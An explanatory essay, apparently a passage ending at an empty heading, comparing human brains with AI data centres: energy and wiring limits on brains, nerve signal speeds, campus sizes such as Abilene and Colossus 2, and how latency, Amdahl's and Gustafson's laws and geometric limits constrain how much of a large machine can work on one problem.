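# Building-sized computers and skull-sized brains: how far computation can be spread over space

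## Brains, data centres and the terms needed to compare them

A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres and runs on about 20 watts. The largest computing campuses built for artificial intelligence (AI) cover several square kilometres and draw around a gigawatt, fifty million times as much power. Many people expect machines to outthink humans by a wide margin, partly because machines don't have to fit inside a skull. Whether greater size gives them this advantage depends on how much of a very large machine can work on one problem at once, since its parts have to exchange data across rooms, buildings and sometimes cities. It also depends on how one measures the brain's computation.

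### What keeps brains small

*Appraising the Brain's Energy Budget* (Raichle and Gusnard, 2002) puts the human brain at about 2 per cent of body weight and about 20 per cent of the body's energy use. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts neurons across species, has estimated that brains use roughly 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so doubling that number would require about 500 more kilocalories a day. A wild animal would have to spend more hours finding food to meet such a need. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated those hours for primates in *Metabolic Constraint Imposes Tradeoff between Body Size and Number of Brain Neurons in Human Evolution* (2012). They concluded that great apes living on raw food cannot get enough energy to support both a very large body and a very large brain. They think cooking freed human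 ancestors from this constraint, but other researchers dispute that.

Birth, the limit most people think of, caps the size of a newborn's brain but constrains the adult brain only indirectly, because a human baby is born with less than 30 per cent of its adult brain size. On the traditional account, a pelvis suited to walking upright leaves a narrow birth canal, which caps the size of the baby's head. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic Hypothesis for Human Altriciality*, argued instead that birth comes when the fetus needs as much energy as the mother's metabolism can supply.

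The two remaining limits, wiring and delay, matter more for a comparison with computers because computers have them too. The brain's outer sheet, the cortex, consists of grey matter, which contains the nerve cells and their short local connections. The white matter beneath it consists of the long fibres (axons) that join distant regions. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species in *A Universal Scaling Law between Gray Matter and White Matter of Cerebral Cortex* (2000) and found that white matter volume grows as grey matter volume raised to the power 1.23, so a brain with ten times the grey matter has about seventeen times the white matter.

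Geometry explains this. If every patch of cortex of a given size sends out the same number of long fibres, and the cortex is equally thick in all species, the number of fibres grows in proportion to the volume of grey matter, G. The length of each fibre grows with the width of the brain, which is proportional to the cube root of G. Total fibre volume therefore grows as G × G^(1/3) = G^(4/3), an exponent of about 1.33. Larger brains have a somewhat thicker cortex, and so less surface for a given volume. Correcting for this lowers the exponent to the measured 1.23. As brains grow, wiring takes up a larger share of the space even if the number of connections per neuron stays the same.

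Nerve fibres are also slow. Comparisons with computers usually give their maximum speed as about 120 metres per second, a figure that goes back to work such as J. B. Hursh's *Conduction Velocity and Diameter of Nerve Fibers* (1939). Hursh found that speed in cat nerves rises in proportion to diameter, by about 6 metres per second for each thousandth of a millimetre. Only the thickest fibres come near 120 metres per second, and they mostly run between the spinal cord and the muscles or skin. Fibres inside the cortex are much thinner. *Feedforward and Feedback Connections Between Areas V1 and V2 of the Monkey Have Similar Rapid Conduction Velocities* (Pascal Girard, Jean-Michel Hupé and Jean Bullier, 2001) reports a typical speed of about 3.5 metres per second between two neighbouring visual areas, and about 0.3 metres per second for fibres that run sideways within one area.

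A signal travelling 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a human brain, would take a little over 1 millisecond at the maximum speed of 120 metres per second and about 43 milliseconds at 3.5 metres per second. Treating the maximum as typical would therefore overstate the brain's signal speed by a factor of more than thirty.

To keep its crossing time unchanged, a larger brain would need thicker fibres, and its wiring would grow much faster than the brain itself. If a brain is twice as long in every direction, each fibre must carry signals twice as fast, so it must be twice as thick, with four times the cross-section. It is also twice as long, so it takes up eight times the volume. If the number of fibres grows eightfold along with the grey matter, the wiring fills 64 times its former volume in a brain that is only eight times as large. Samuel Wang and colleagues found in *Functional Trade-Offs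 in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (2008) that, from shrews to whales, only a select set of thick fibres keeps the time to cross the cortex at between 1 and 5 milliseconds. These fibres take up extra volume, and the rest of the traffic travels more slowly. James Ringo and colleagues conjectured in *Time Is of the Essence* (1994) that the two halves of the human brain specialise in different tasks because sending time-critical work back and forth between them would take too long.

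None of this strictly limits brains to human size. A human brain weighs 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms, an African elephant's 4 to 5, and a sperm whale's about 8. But weight is not a direct measure of thinking ability. *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, three times the human total, but only 5.6 billion in the cerebral cortex, where humans have around 16 billion.

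### From chip to campus

An engineer can deal with the energy limit by ordering a bigger grid connection, and a computer's size is not limited by anything like birth. Engineers make the machine larger by adding more of the same small unit, the chip.

For AI that chip is usually a GPU (graphics processing unit), a processor that does many simple calculations at once. The piece of silicon inside it is about the size of a large postage stamp. Computing power differs from one generation of chips to the next, so the research group Epoch AI measures it in "H100-equivalents". Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022. Each Nvidia chip in the newest data centres counts as about two and a half H100-equivalents.

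The next unit up is the rack, a cabinet about the size of a wardrobe. In Nvidia's current design, 72 GPUs share a rack and exchange data over short, very fast connections.

Abilene in Texas is a good example of both a building and a campus, because its builder and outside analysts have described it in detail. OpenAI uses the site and the software company Oracle owns the chips. The developer, Crusoe (2025), designed each of its eight buildings to operate up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about 700 racks, on a single network. One building has a floor area of about 45,000 square metres. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the power for computing equipment at 103 megawatts per building. That is about 2 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the servers and network, as much as a hundred human brains use.

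Oracle reported in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the campus's eight planned buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around the start of November. The full campus has 824 megawatts of computing equipment and could hold about 400,000 chips if every building were filled to its design limit. Epoch AI measured the main buildings at 0.36 square kilometres and the whole site, including substations and cooling plant, at 3.5 square kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a pulse could cross the site in about 10 microseconds. A typical cortical signal takes some four thousand times as long to cross a brain, though network switches along the way add to the machine's crossing time.

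Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest campus, ahead of Abilene. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX.

| Campus | Power for computing equipment | Peak computation, in H100-equivalents | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | at least 440,000 from Nvidia in June 2026, more since |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | about 500,000 from Amazon in October 2025, in 7 of today's 18 buildings |
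| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | about 400,000 from Nvidia, if filled to the design limit |

The chip count for Colossus 2 comes from SpaceX's stock-market filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches the filing's successive batches of 110,000, 110,000 and at least 220,000 processors to the cooling equipment visible in satellite pictures. The site's computing capacity has grown by about a third since June. A chip count alone is misleading, as New Carlisle, which Amazon built and the AI company Anthropic uses, shows. Its half-million chips in October 2025 were Trainium2s, which Amazon designed, and were equivalent to only 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

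These numbers go out of date quickly. In mid-2024 the leading sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents each. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's calculations, while the brains of human ancestors took two or three million years to triple in size.

The figures are estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about four times in five. The figures exclude cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 per cent and explain why Crusoe describes Abilene as a 1.2-gigawatt site. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

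A campus need not be one computer, which matters more for the comparison with brains. Epoch AI defines a data centre as a group of buildings with a common owner or operator, as a rule of thumb less than 10 kilometres apart, which "may or may not be networked together". Operators can also divide a campus among users. In August 2026 Colossus 2 had three: Anthropic, the coding tool Cursor and SpaceXAI itself. The 86 billion neurons of a brain belong to one person, whereas a campus of half a million chips may be working on one task or on a million unrelated ones, with the same power rating in both cases.

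Operators can also link campuses to each other. Google has several campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and several around Columbus, Ohio, and those in each area are close enough together to join by optical fibre. Linking campuses within an area increases the distance between chips from metres to tens of kilometres, and linking more distant campuses increases it to hundreds or thousands.

### What the chips compute and what they send each other

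An AI model is a very large formula whose constants come from data. The constants are its **parameters**. A toy model that predicts the price of a flat from its floor area might have two of them, w and b:

price = w × area + b

Suppose w is 2 and b is 50, with prices in thousands of euros and areas in square metres. **Running** the model, which engineers also call inference, means using it to produce an output without changing w or b. For a flat of 100 square metres, the output is 2 × 100 + 50 = 250.

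That calculation took one multiplication and one addition, or two **FLOP**. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers that may have a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A person with pencil and paper might manage a tenth of a FLOP/s. Epoch puts Abilene at 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, using a coarse format with only 8 bits per number. The H100 does about half as many operations per second at 16 bits, a more common precision for training, as it does at 8. All such hardware figures are peaks. The used throughput, which counts only operations that go into useful work, is always lower. Utilisation is the used throughput divided by the peak. At 40 per cent utilisation, Abilene would do 8 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. The equivalent figure for a brain is much harder to determine, and published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

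**Training** is the process that sets the parameters. Suppose the flat sold for 270, so the model's prediction was 20 too low. Raising either parameter would help, but w is multiplied by the area, which is 100, so a small change in w moves the prediction a hundred times as far as the same change in b. The usual method changes each parameter in proportion to its effect. It might raise w by 0.04 and b by 0.0004, which lifts the prediction to about 254, and then move on to the next flat. Training ends when, after enough flats, the predictions stop improving.

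The list of changes, here 0.04 and 0.0004, is the **gradient**. (Mathematicians reserve the word for the slopes used to calculate the changes, but both lists have the same length, which is what matters for communication.) The gradient has one number for each parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters has a gradient of a trillion numbers, which fill 2 terabytes at two bytes each. When many chips train one model on different portions of the data, each calculates its own gradient, and they have to combine the results before they can all take the same next step. Other ways of dividing the work create different patterns of traffic, but they all require the chips to send each other data.

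How long the sending takes depends on two properties of the link. **Latency** is the time a signal needs to get from one end to the other, however short the message. A phone call by satellite has a noticeable lag because of it. **Bandwidth** is the amount of data the link carries per second, and a film downloads slowly when there is too little. For a single message,

time to arrive = latency + size ÷ bandwidth

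If the 2-terabyte gradient is sent over 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre with a bandwidth of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, the first bit arrives after 5 milliseconds, the time light needs for the journey. The last bit arrives 40 seconds later, because it takes that long to feed 2,000 gigabytes into the fibre at 50 gigabytes per second. Doubling the bandwidth cuts the wait to 20 seconds, whereas moving the two ends to within 10 kilometres of each other saves less than 5 milliseconds.

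If the message is a single number, however, it arrives after 5 milliseconds, and shortening the distance would make it arrive sooner but adding bandwidth would not. This delay becomes a problem when a calculation consists of many short exchanges, each of which has to wait for the reply to the one before. A thousand such round trips over the same fibre take 10 seconds, even if they carry only a few kilobytes in total.

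Brains also have both properties. About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of the human brain. Each fibre is slow, so latency is high, but they all carry signals at the same time.

### Three positions

People who have thought about the difference in size between brains and machines disagree about what it is worth.

One view is that size gives machines a very large advantage, because builders can keep adding chips well beyond the volume of a skull, and signals between chips travel so much faster than nerve impulses that a campus-sized system could still work as one mind.

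Others hold that distance cancels much of this advantage, because chips that are further apart spend more of their time moving data and waiting for it, so each addition to the machine contributes less to any one problem.

Another objection is that an operation in a chip and an event in a brain are different things, so the ratio of their numbers does not measure how much better the machine can think.

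## The case that size gives machines a very large advantage

### From Moravec to the present

In the 1970s Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Stanford University, was trying to make a vehicle steer itself using a television camera. His program needed several minutes of computing for each picture. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) blamed the slow progress of AI mainly on small machines. He estimated that they were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He expected hardware to close the gap within ten years and saw no reason for growth to stop there. He asked what "a really big computer" would be like once pocket calculators could out-think people.

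In his popular essay *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec wrote that moving a human brain into a manufactured body would not help people keep up with machines, because it does nothing about "the limited and fixed intelligence of the brain".

Moravec's dates were wrong. No machine of the late 1980s thought as well as a human, and in 1998 he predicted that cheap hardware of the necessary power would arrive in the 2020s. But the comparison between a fixed brain and a growing machine doesn't depend on the dates, and later writers kept it. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala took as his baseline the smallest computer that would match a brain in processing power and memory. He counted any hardware beyond that as an advantage for the machine, since people cannot drastically upgrade their brains.

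The most often quoted version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software. Two of the hardware advantages concern size. Signals travel faster in a machine, so it can be larger than a brain and still work as a single unit. A machine can also keep gaining parts, whereas the skull and the energy supply limit the number of neurons in a brain. Computer hardware, Bostrom wrote, is "indefinitely scalable up to very high physical limits". His wider conclusion does not depend on size, because, as he writes in an endnote, machines come out ahead even if some of the ten advantages are illusory, provided that at least one is large enough.

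The blogger Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) brought to a much wider audience the argument that a computer can grow to any size, while the skull fixes the size of a brain. One recent version, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), emphasizes speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand switching steps to do the work of one neural event, it would still be ten thousand times faster at a billion steps a second.

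### The steps of the argument

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. People cannot enlarge their brains, but the owner of a computer can enlarge the computer.
2. Signals in machines travel over a million times faster than signals in nerves, so a machine can be far larger than a brain before delay becomes a problem.
3. More computation has so far brought more capability.
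4. Builders can therefore make machines that are larger, and more capable, than any brain could become.

The first step has held up well. Bostrom adds that heat also limits brains, a point people rarely mention. Blood carries the heat away, and its flow may already be close to the most a brain can manage. Computers have meanwhile kept growing. When Bostrom wrote, the fastest computer was China's Tianhe-2, which drew 17.6 megawatts. The computing equipment at Abilene can draw nearly fifty times as much.

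The early evidence for the third step came from robot vision. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec matched thirty years of results to the speed of the computers that produced them, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Computer speed | What a vision program could do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow a complex grey patch, as smart bombs did |
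| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the rough three-dimensional layout of a space |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find a solid object in clutter |

The last two rows were partly projections. Programs had already found objects in clutter at 10 MIPS, but they took about an hour, and Moravec inferred that a machine a thousand times faster would need only seconds. Faster hardware also changed researchers' methods. At 10 MIPS, programs read printed text using letter shapes that programmers had described by hand, but past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

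Language models have continued the pattern. Developers now train them with many times more computation than before, and the models have become much more capable. This supports the third step, but it is less direct evidence about size than it seems, because a small machine can do the same total computation by running for longer. A machine with a tenth of the chips would need two and a half years for a training run that takes the larger one three months. In such a case size mainly saves time, although in a fast-moving field that may decide whether anyone attempts the project.

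Sotala also cited studies that link larger brains to higher intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than humans, and that human achievements owe a great deal to the particular architecture of the human brain. Both can be true if extra computation helps only a brain or program whose design can use it. In that case, the third step is a claim about the designs that engineers have tried so far, and it may not hold for the next design.

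It is also hard to say what a mind would do with more room. Bostrom points out that people can hold only four or five items in working memory, and suggests that a machine that could hold more might grasp at a glance relationships that humans have to work out laboriously. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram notes that human languages have around 30,000 common words, and asks whether brain size sets that number and whether bigger brains could handle millions.

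### The largest system that can reply in ten milliseconds

Bostrom supports the second step by calculating how large a system can be if any two of its parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply in less than 10 milliseconds.

The signal has half the time, 5 milliseconds, to travel each way. The greatest distance between two parts is therefore the signal speed multiplied by 0.005 seconds. If the system is a sphere, that distance is its diameter, d, and its volume is π/6 × d³. For the fastest nerve fibres,

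d = 120 m/s × 0.005 s = 0.6 m

volume = π/6 × (0.6 m)³ = 0.11 m³

For the machine, Bostrom's main text mentions the full speed of light, but an endnote gives the speed he used as 70 per cent of it, close to the speed of light in optical fibre. That is 210,000 kilometres per second, so

d = 210,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,050 km

volume = π/6 × (1,050 km)³ = 6.1 × 10¹⁷ m³

Both results agree with the book. The machine would be slightly wider than Ceres, the dwarf planet between Mars and Jupiter. At the full speed of light its volume would be 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres.

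Bostrom describes the machine as eighteen orders of magnitude larger than the brain, and most of that comes from cubing the ratio of their diameters to compare volumes. The ratios of speed and diameter are both about 1.75 million, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁸ when cubed. Data centres stand on the ground, so only their area counts. A disc 1,050 kilometres across would still cover about 870,000 square kilometres, which is more than Texas and some 250,000 times the area of the Abilene site.

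At 120 metres per second, the largest sphere that passes the test has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, or 110 litres. That is room for more than eighty human brains, so delay would not be what keeps the human brain at its present size. At the more typical cortical speed of 3.5 metres per second, the largest sphere is 1.75 centimetres across and holds less than 3 millilitres, about half a teaspoon. A signal and its reply at that speed take about 86 milliseconds to travel between the ends of a human brain, which is far too long to pass the test, so only the select thick fibres are fast enough.

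Evidently a brain can work as one mind even though most of its long-distance signals miss Bostrom's 10-millisecond limit. That limit is a convenient round number, and nobody has shown that a mind needs replies that fast. The actual delays in brains may be a better benchmark for the machine.

### One crossing of the brain, in kilometres of fibre

In the 43 milliseconds that a typical cortical signal takes to cross the brain, light in optical fibre travels about 8,600 kilometres, roughly the distance from London to San Francisco.

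The result depends heavily on which nerve fibre one chooses.

| Signal in the brain | Delay, one way | Fibre with the same delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm at the maximum speed, 120 m/s | 1.25 ms | 250 km |
| Across the cortex on the select thick fibres | 1 to 5 ms | 200 to 1,000 km |
| 15 cm at a typical cortical speed, 3.5 m/s | 43 ms | 8,600 km |
| Longest delay in the central nervous system that Bostrom cites | 100 ms | 20,000 km |

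The last distance is halfway round the Earth. Practical distances are shorter because real cables take detours and equipment along the route adds delay. But even the distance in the most cautious row is enough for several campuses in one region, and the typical speed would allow a machine with parts on two continents.

This result strongly supports the size argument, but it holds only for short signals. The 2-terabyte gradient in the earlier example would still take 40 seconds to send, whether the link ran to the next building or to San Francisco.

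### The premises that carry the argument

Even if every number above is right, the conclusion follows only if operations in a brain and in a machine are comparable and the parts of a large machine can work together on one problem.

Without the first, nobody could say when a machine has passed the brain, or by how much. Moravec's 1978 essays supply a common unit. If a system can move from its present state to any of N equally likely next states, and the move takes t seconds, then

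computing power = log₂(N) ÷ t, in bits per second

Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and treated each as a switch that can change a thousand times a second. The brain then has 2^(40 billion) possible next states, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 40 billion bits. Dividing by a thousandth of a second gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second, roughly a million times the power of the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time. This figure depends on treating a neuron as a simple switch, and other assumptions give very different answers. The estimates that Sotala collected for running a mind range from 10¹¹ FLOP/s, for a program that can use any method that works, to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, for a detailed copy of a brain.

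Moravec's unit also makes the second premise easy to miss, because the powers of separate machines add up, as FLOP/s do. A thousand unconnected computers score exactly as high as a thousand computers on a network. Moravec himself wrote that a roomful of isolated small computers was unlikely to be of much use, and he sketched a network to join up to a million of them.

In Moravec's design, each processor could send a message to any other every quarter of a microsecond, and the message would arrive after one microsecond. The circuitry needed per processor grows as the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. Going from a thousand processors to a million doubles the logarithm, so each processor needs about four times as much circuitry, and Moravec calculated that the whole network would cost no more than the processors. But light travels only 200 metres through fibre in a microsecond,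 so the million processors would have to fit into a large building even if the switches took no time.

A network lets the parts communicate, but the problem must also be one that they can share. Sotala used Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, to show how much this matters. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, n processors speed the task up by a factor of

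1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

If 95 per cent of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it about 20 times faster than one processor, and a million are hardly any faster than a thousand. Sotala countered with the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with larger machines usually take on larger problems. The parallel part of the work then grows while the sequential part stays about the same, so the extra processors remain in use. Sotala concluded that a much larger machine might think no faster than a smaller one but could keep more in mind and follow more trains of thought at once.

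Under the definition in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), a set of networked computers could count as a single superintelligence, but a company or the scientific community could not. Although each of these groups can do things that no individual can, it is not an intellect and performs worse than a human brain in many fields. A campus full of chips might count as one mind or as many, depending on how closely its parts work together.

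Greater speed makes close cooperation over a distance harder. Anders Sandberg, who has studied the physics of planet-sized minds, notes that the faster a system processes information, the longer its internal delays seem to it. For a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, Bostrom's 10-millisecond exchange would feel like a wait of nearly three hours. Bostrom, who also describes a machine the size of a dwarf planet, suggests that very fast minds that need to work as a team might move into computers in the same building to reduce such delays.

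## The case that distance limits how much of a large machine can work together

In the 1960s, some engineers expected single computers to reach their limits soon and wanted to connect many computers to work on one problem. Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, replied in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* that too much of the work could not be shared among them.

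### Work that has to run in sequence

About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed at the time were "data management housekeeping", which seemed to have to run in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve that share. But with 20 per cent of the work still sequential, the job would run only five times faster even if the other 80 per cent took no time. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

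Sotala used the formula now called Amdahl's law, although Amdahl's own paper contains no equations. By this formula, if 1 per cent of a job has to run in sequence, 1,024 processors finish it 91 times faster than one, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster.

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported that a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three physical simulations between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster than one processor would. The simulations had sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200.

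The explanation is the point that Sotala took from Gustafson: people with larger machines take on larger problems, for instance by simulating on a finer grid. Gustafson therefore started from the sequential share, s′, of the running time on a machine with N processors, and asked how many times longer one processor would need for the enlarged job:

scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

For s′ = 0.8 per cent and 1,024 processors, this gives 1,016. Amdahl's formula gives the same result for the enlarged job, because its sequential part would take up only about 0.0008 per cent of the time on a single processor. Gustafson's machine could therefore do a thousand times more work in the same time, but it could not finish the original job a thousand times sooner.

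Neither formula includes distance, and both would hold if signals were instantaneous. Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium*, connected the two subjects by treating a supercomputer as a uniform substance that computes everywhere and carries signals at a limited speed. In their model,

time = work ÷ computing power + data ÷ memory bandwidth + distance ÷ signal speed

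The first two terms shrink as the machine grows. The last term acts like the sequential part in Amdahl's law because extra hardware cannot shorten it. It also increases with the width of the machine.

### The most work that can count

Suppose someone at the centre of an enormous machine needs an answer in T seconds. If signals travel at speed v, a processor further away than vT cannot contribute, because its result would arrive too late. The useful processors therefore lie inside a sphere of radius vT. If each cubic metre of machine does p operations per second,

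work ≤ p × 4/3 π (vT)³ × T

The right-hand side contains T four times, so the limit grows as T⁴. Twice the time allows sixteen times the work, because eight times as many processors are within reach and each can run for twice as long. Data centres spread over the ground, so a disc is the more realistic shape. If each square metre does q operations per second,

work ≤ q × π (vT)² × T

and the limit grows as T³. Both formulas are generous, since a processor near the edge would have to send off its result almost as soon as it started. Allowing for this divides the limit by four for the sphere and by three for the disc, but leaves the powers of T unchanged.

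The formulas also give the shortest possible time for a job of a given size. For a machine spread over the ground, this time falls only as the cube root of q, the computing power per square metre. To halve it, a builder has to fit eight times as much computing power into every square metre, or sixteen times as much into every cubic metre of a solid machine. Adding processors around the edge does not lower this minimum.

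To see how the limit sets in, suppose processors are spaced one centimetre apart in a square field, and each does one operation per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). Signals travel 20 centimetres per nanosecond, as in optical fibre. The processors must do a billion operations, which divide perfectly among them, and then send one signal across the field.

| Processors | Width of the field | Computing | Crossing | Total |
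|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.2 m | 10,000 ns | 16 ns | 10,016 ns |
| 1 million | 10 m | 1,000 ns | 50 ns | 1,050 ns |
| 10 million | 32 m | 100 ns | 158 ns | 258 ns |
| 100 million | 100 m | 10 ns | 500 ns | 510 ns |

Going from 100,000 processors to a million makes the job almost ten times faster. Increasing the number to 10 million makes it only another four times faster, and increasing it to 100 million slows it down. The job would therefore run fastest on the largest machine if most of its processors were left idle. In Karp and colleagues' model, small problems also run fastest on part of the machine.

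They also compared two hypothetical flat computers, one made of Nvidia A100 chips (the generation before the H100) laid edge to edge, and the other made of chips a billion times more powerful per unit area. For the standard scientific algorithms they studied, the better chips cut the shortest possible running time by not much more than a factor of a thousand, the cube root of a billion.

David Fisher (1988) proved a more general version of the limit in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*. It accounts for the number of operations and also for a problem's inputs and outputs, which take up space, so some of them have to travel a long way. Fisher applied it to multiplying two matrices, or square tables of numbers, which is also most of the arithmetic in today's AI models. Each number in the result combines a row of one table with a column of the other, so the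 standard method takes about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows and n columns. The shortest time is then proportional to n on a flat machine and to n^(3/4) in a solid one.

Stout (2024), in *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space*, shows that machines whose processors are linked only to their neighbours can come within a constant factor of both limits. Multiplying two tables, each with 10,000 rows and columns, takes one processor about 10¹² steps. It takes a flat machine with 100 million processors about 10,000 steps, and a solid one with a billion about 1,000. If signals took no time, 10¹² processors could do all the multiplications at once and add up the results in pairs, finishing in about 15 steps. Stout reports that on a flat machine, neither a cleverer method nor more processors can improve on the limit by more than a constant factor.

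All these examples take only microseconds. In one second, light in fibre could travel five times round the Earth, so distance hardly limits a job that lasts for seconds and combines its results only once. Distance matters more when a job has many steps that each need results from the whole machine, because signals must cross the machine at every step. Over a million such steps, signals would take 10 seconds in total to cross the Abilene site, but only a hundredth of a second to cross a rack 2 metres wide.

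### Why long wires are hard to avoid

Much of the theory of parallel computing in the 1980s assumed that messages between processors took little or no time. Some people concluded that a machine shaped like a branching tree could solve extremely hard puzzles quickly by trying every possibility at once. In *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers* (1987), Paul Vitányi objected that such a machine has to fit into physical space.

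A puzzle with 60 yes-or-no choices has 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion, so the machine needs that many processors to test them all at once. If signals were instant, it could hand out the combinations in 60 steps, which would take 60 nanoseconds at one step per nanosecond. But if each processor takes up one cubic millimetre, the most compact arrangement is a ball with a radius of 650 metres, and a signal in fibre needs more than 3,000 nanoseconds to travel from the centre to the edge. Every three further choices double the radius, and so double the travel time. The time still grows exponentially with the number of choices, as it does on one processor, although far more slowly.

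Vitányi also calculated how long the wires inside such machines must be. A popular design was the hypercube, which Thinking Machines used in its 65,536-processor Connection Machine. Each processor has a binary number, and wires join processors whose numbers differ in one digit. Each hop changes one digit, so a message can cross a million-processor machine in at most 20 hops. But however the builder arranges the processors, the average wire must be at least 1.4 processor widths long in a machine with a million processors and about 70 in one with a trillion. Total wire length grows at least roughly as N^(4/3), where N is the number of processors, and simple geometry gives the same exponent for the brain's white matter.

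Vitányi thought that very large computers might end up as meshes, in which each processor has links only to its neighbours. Bilardi and Preparata (1995), in *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, concluded that once machines reach the physical limits on signal speed and component size, only meshes can keep growing. A mesh's wires stay short however large the machine becomes, but a message to the far side has to pass through all the processors in between. Such a machine therefore suits work in which most messages go only a short way.

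The time signals take to travel can also favour using many processors. *Processor—Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* (Bilardi and Preparata, 1997) proved that N processors can be more than N times as fast as one. A single processor that works on a lot of data needs a large memory, and most of that memory has to be far away. If the data can be divided among many processors, each can keep its share close by and spend less time fetching it.

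Bilardi and Preparata called their perspective provocative because they expected technology to approach those limits only gradually. In *Efficient Execution of Sequential Instruction Streams by Physical Machines*, a thesis that Bilardi supervised, Emanuele Milani acknowledges that modern machines are still far from the limits, but adds that slow and narrow links between components already have similar effects.

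### Delay in the machine's own steps

Bostrom allowed the brain and the machine the same 10 milliseconds for a signal and its reply. A busy neuron fires about once in that time, while a processor with a clock rate of 1 gigahertz, somewhat slower than a modern AI chip, goes through ten million cycles. The machine's wait is therefore far longer if it is measured by how much a part of the system could have done in that time.

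Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the delay in a system's own steps:

delay in steps = length ÷ (signal speed × duration of a step)

For a brain, Sandberg used a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, which gives a delay of one step. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later essay on planet-sized computers, uses the brain's range of delays and a step of 10 milliseconds to get 0.1 to 10 steps. The table applies the same method to the distances in the previous sections.

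| System | Delay, one way | Duration of a step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, select thick fibres | 1 to 5 ms | 10 ms | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Brain, typical cortical fibres | 43 ms | 10 ms | 4 |
| One microprocessor | 0.3 ns | 1 ns | 0.3 |
| Rack, 2 m | 10 ns | 1 ns | 10 |
| Abilene site | 10 µs | 1 ns | 10,000 |
| Bostrom's machine, 1,050 km | 5 ms | 1 ns | 5 million |

A computer that matched the brain's delay of four steps would be less than a metre wide. If it instead matched the brain's delay in milliseconds, the distance would be 8,600 kilometres.

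This is a serious objection to the claim that a machine could be a million times faster than a brain and vastly larger, yet just as closely connected. Faster signals allow a machine to take faster steps or to be wider, but more of one leaves less room for the other. If the machine's steps are faster than a brain's by the same factor as its signals, a signal travels no farther in each step than it would in a brain.

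But the comparison assumes that one clock cycle corresponds to one firing of a neuron, which is doubtful. A neuron adds up signals from thousands of connections before it fires, and a processor may need many cycles to do the same work. The companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book allowed a thousand switching steps for one neural event. On that assumption, the equivalent of one neural event takes a microsecond and the Abilene site is only ten of these longer steps wide, at the upper end of the range for the brain. The size of this correction depends on how one converts neural activity into computation.

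### How a wide machine can still be useful

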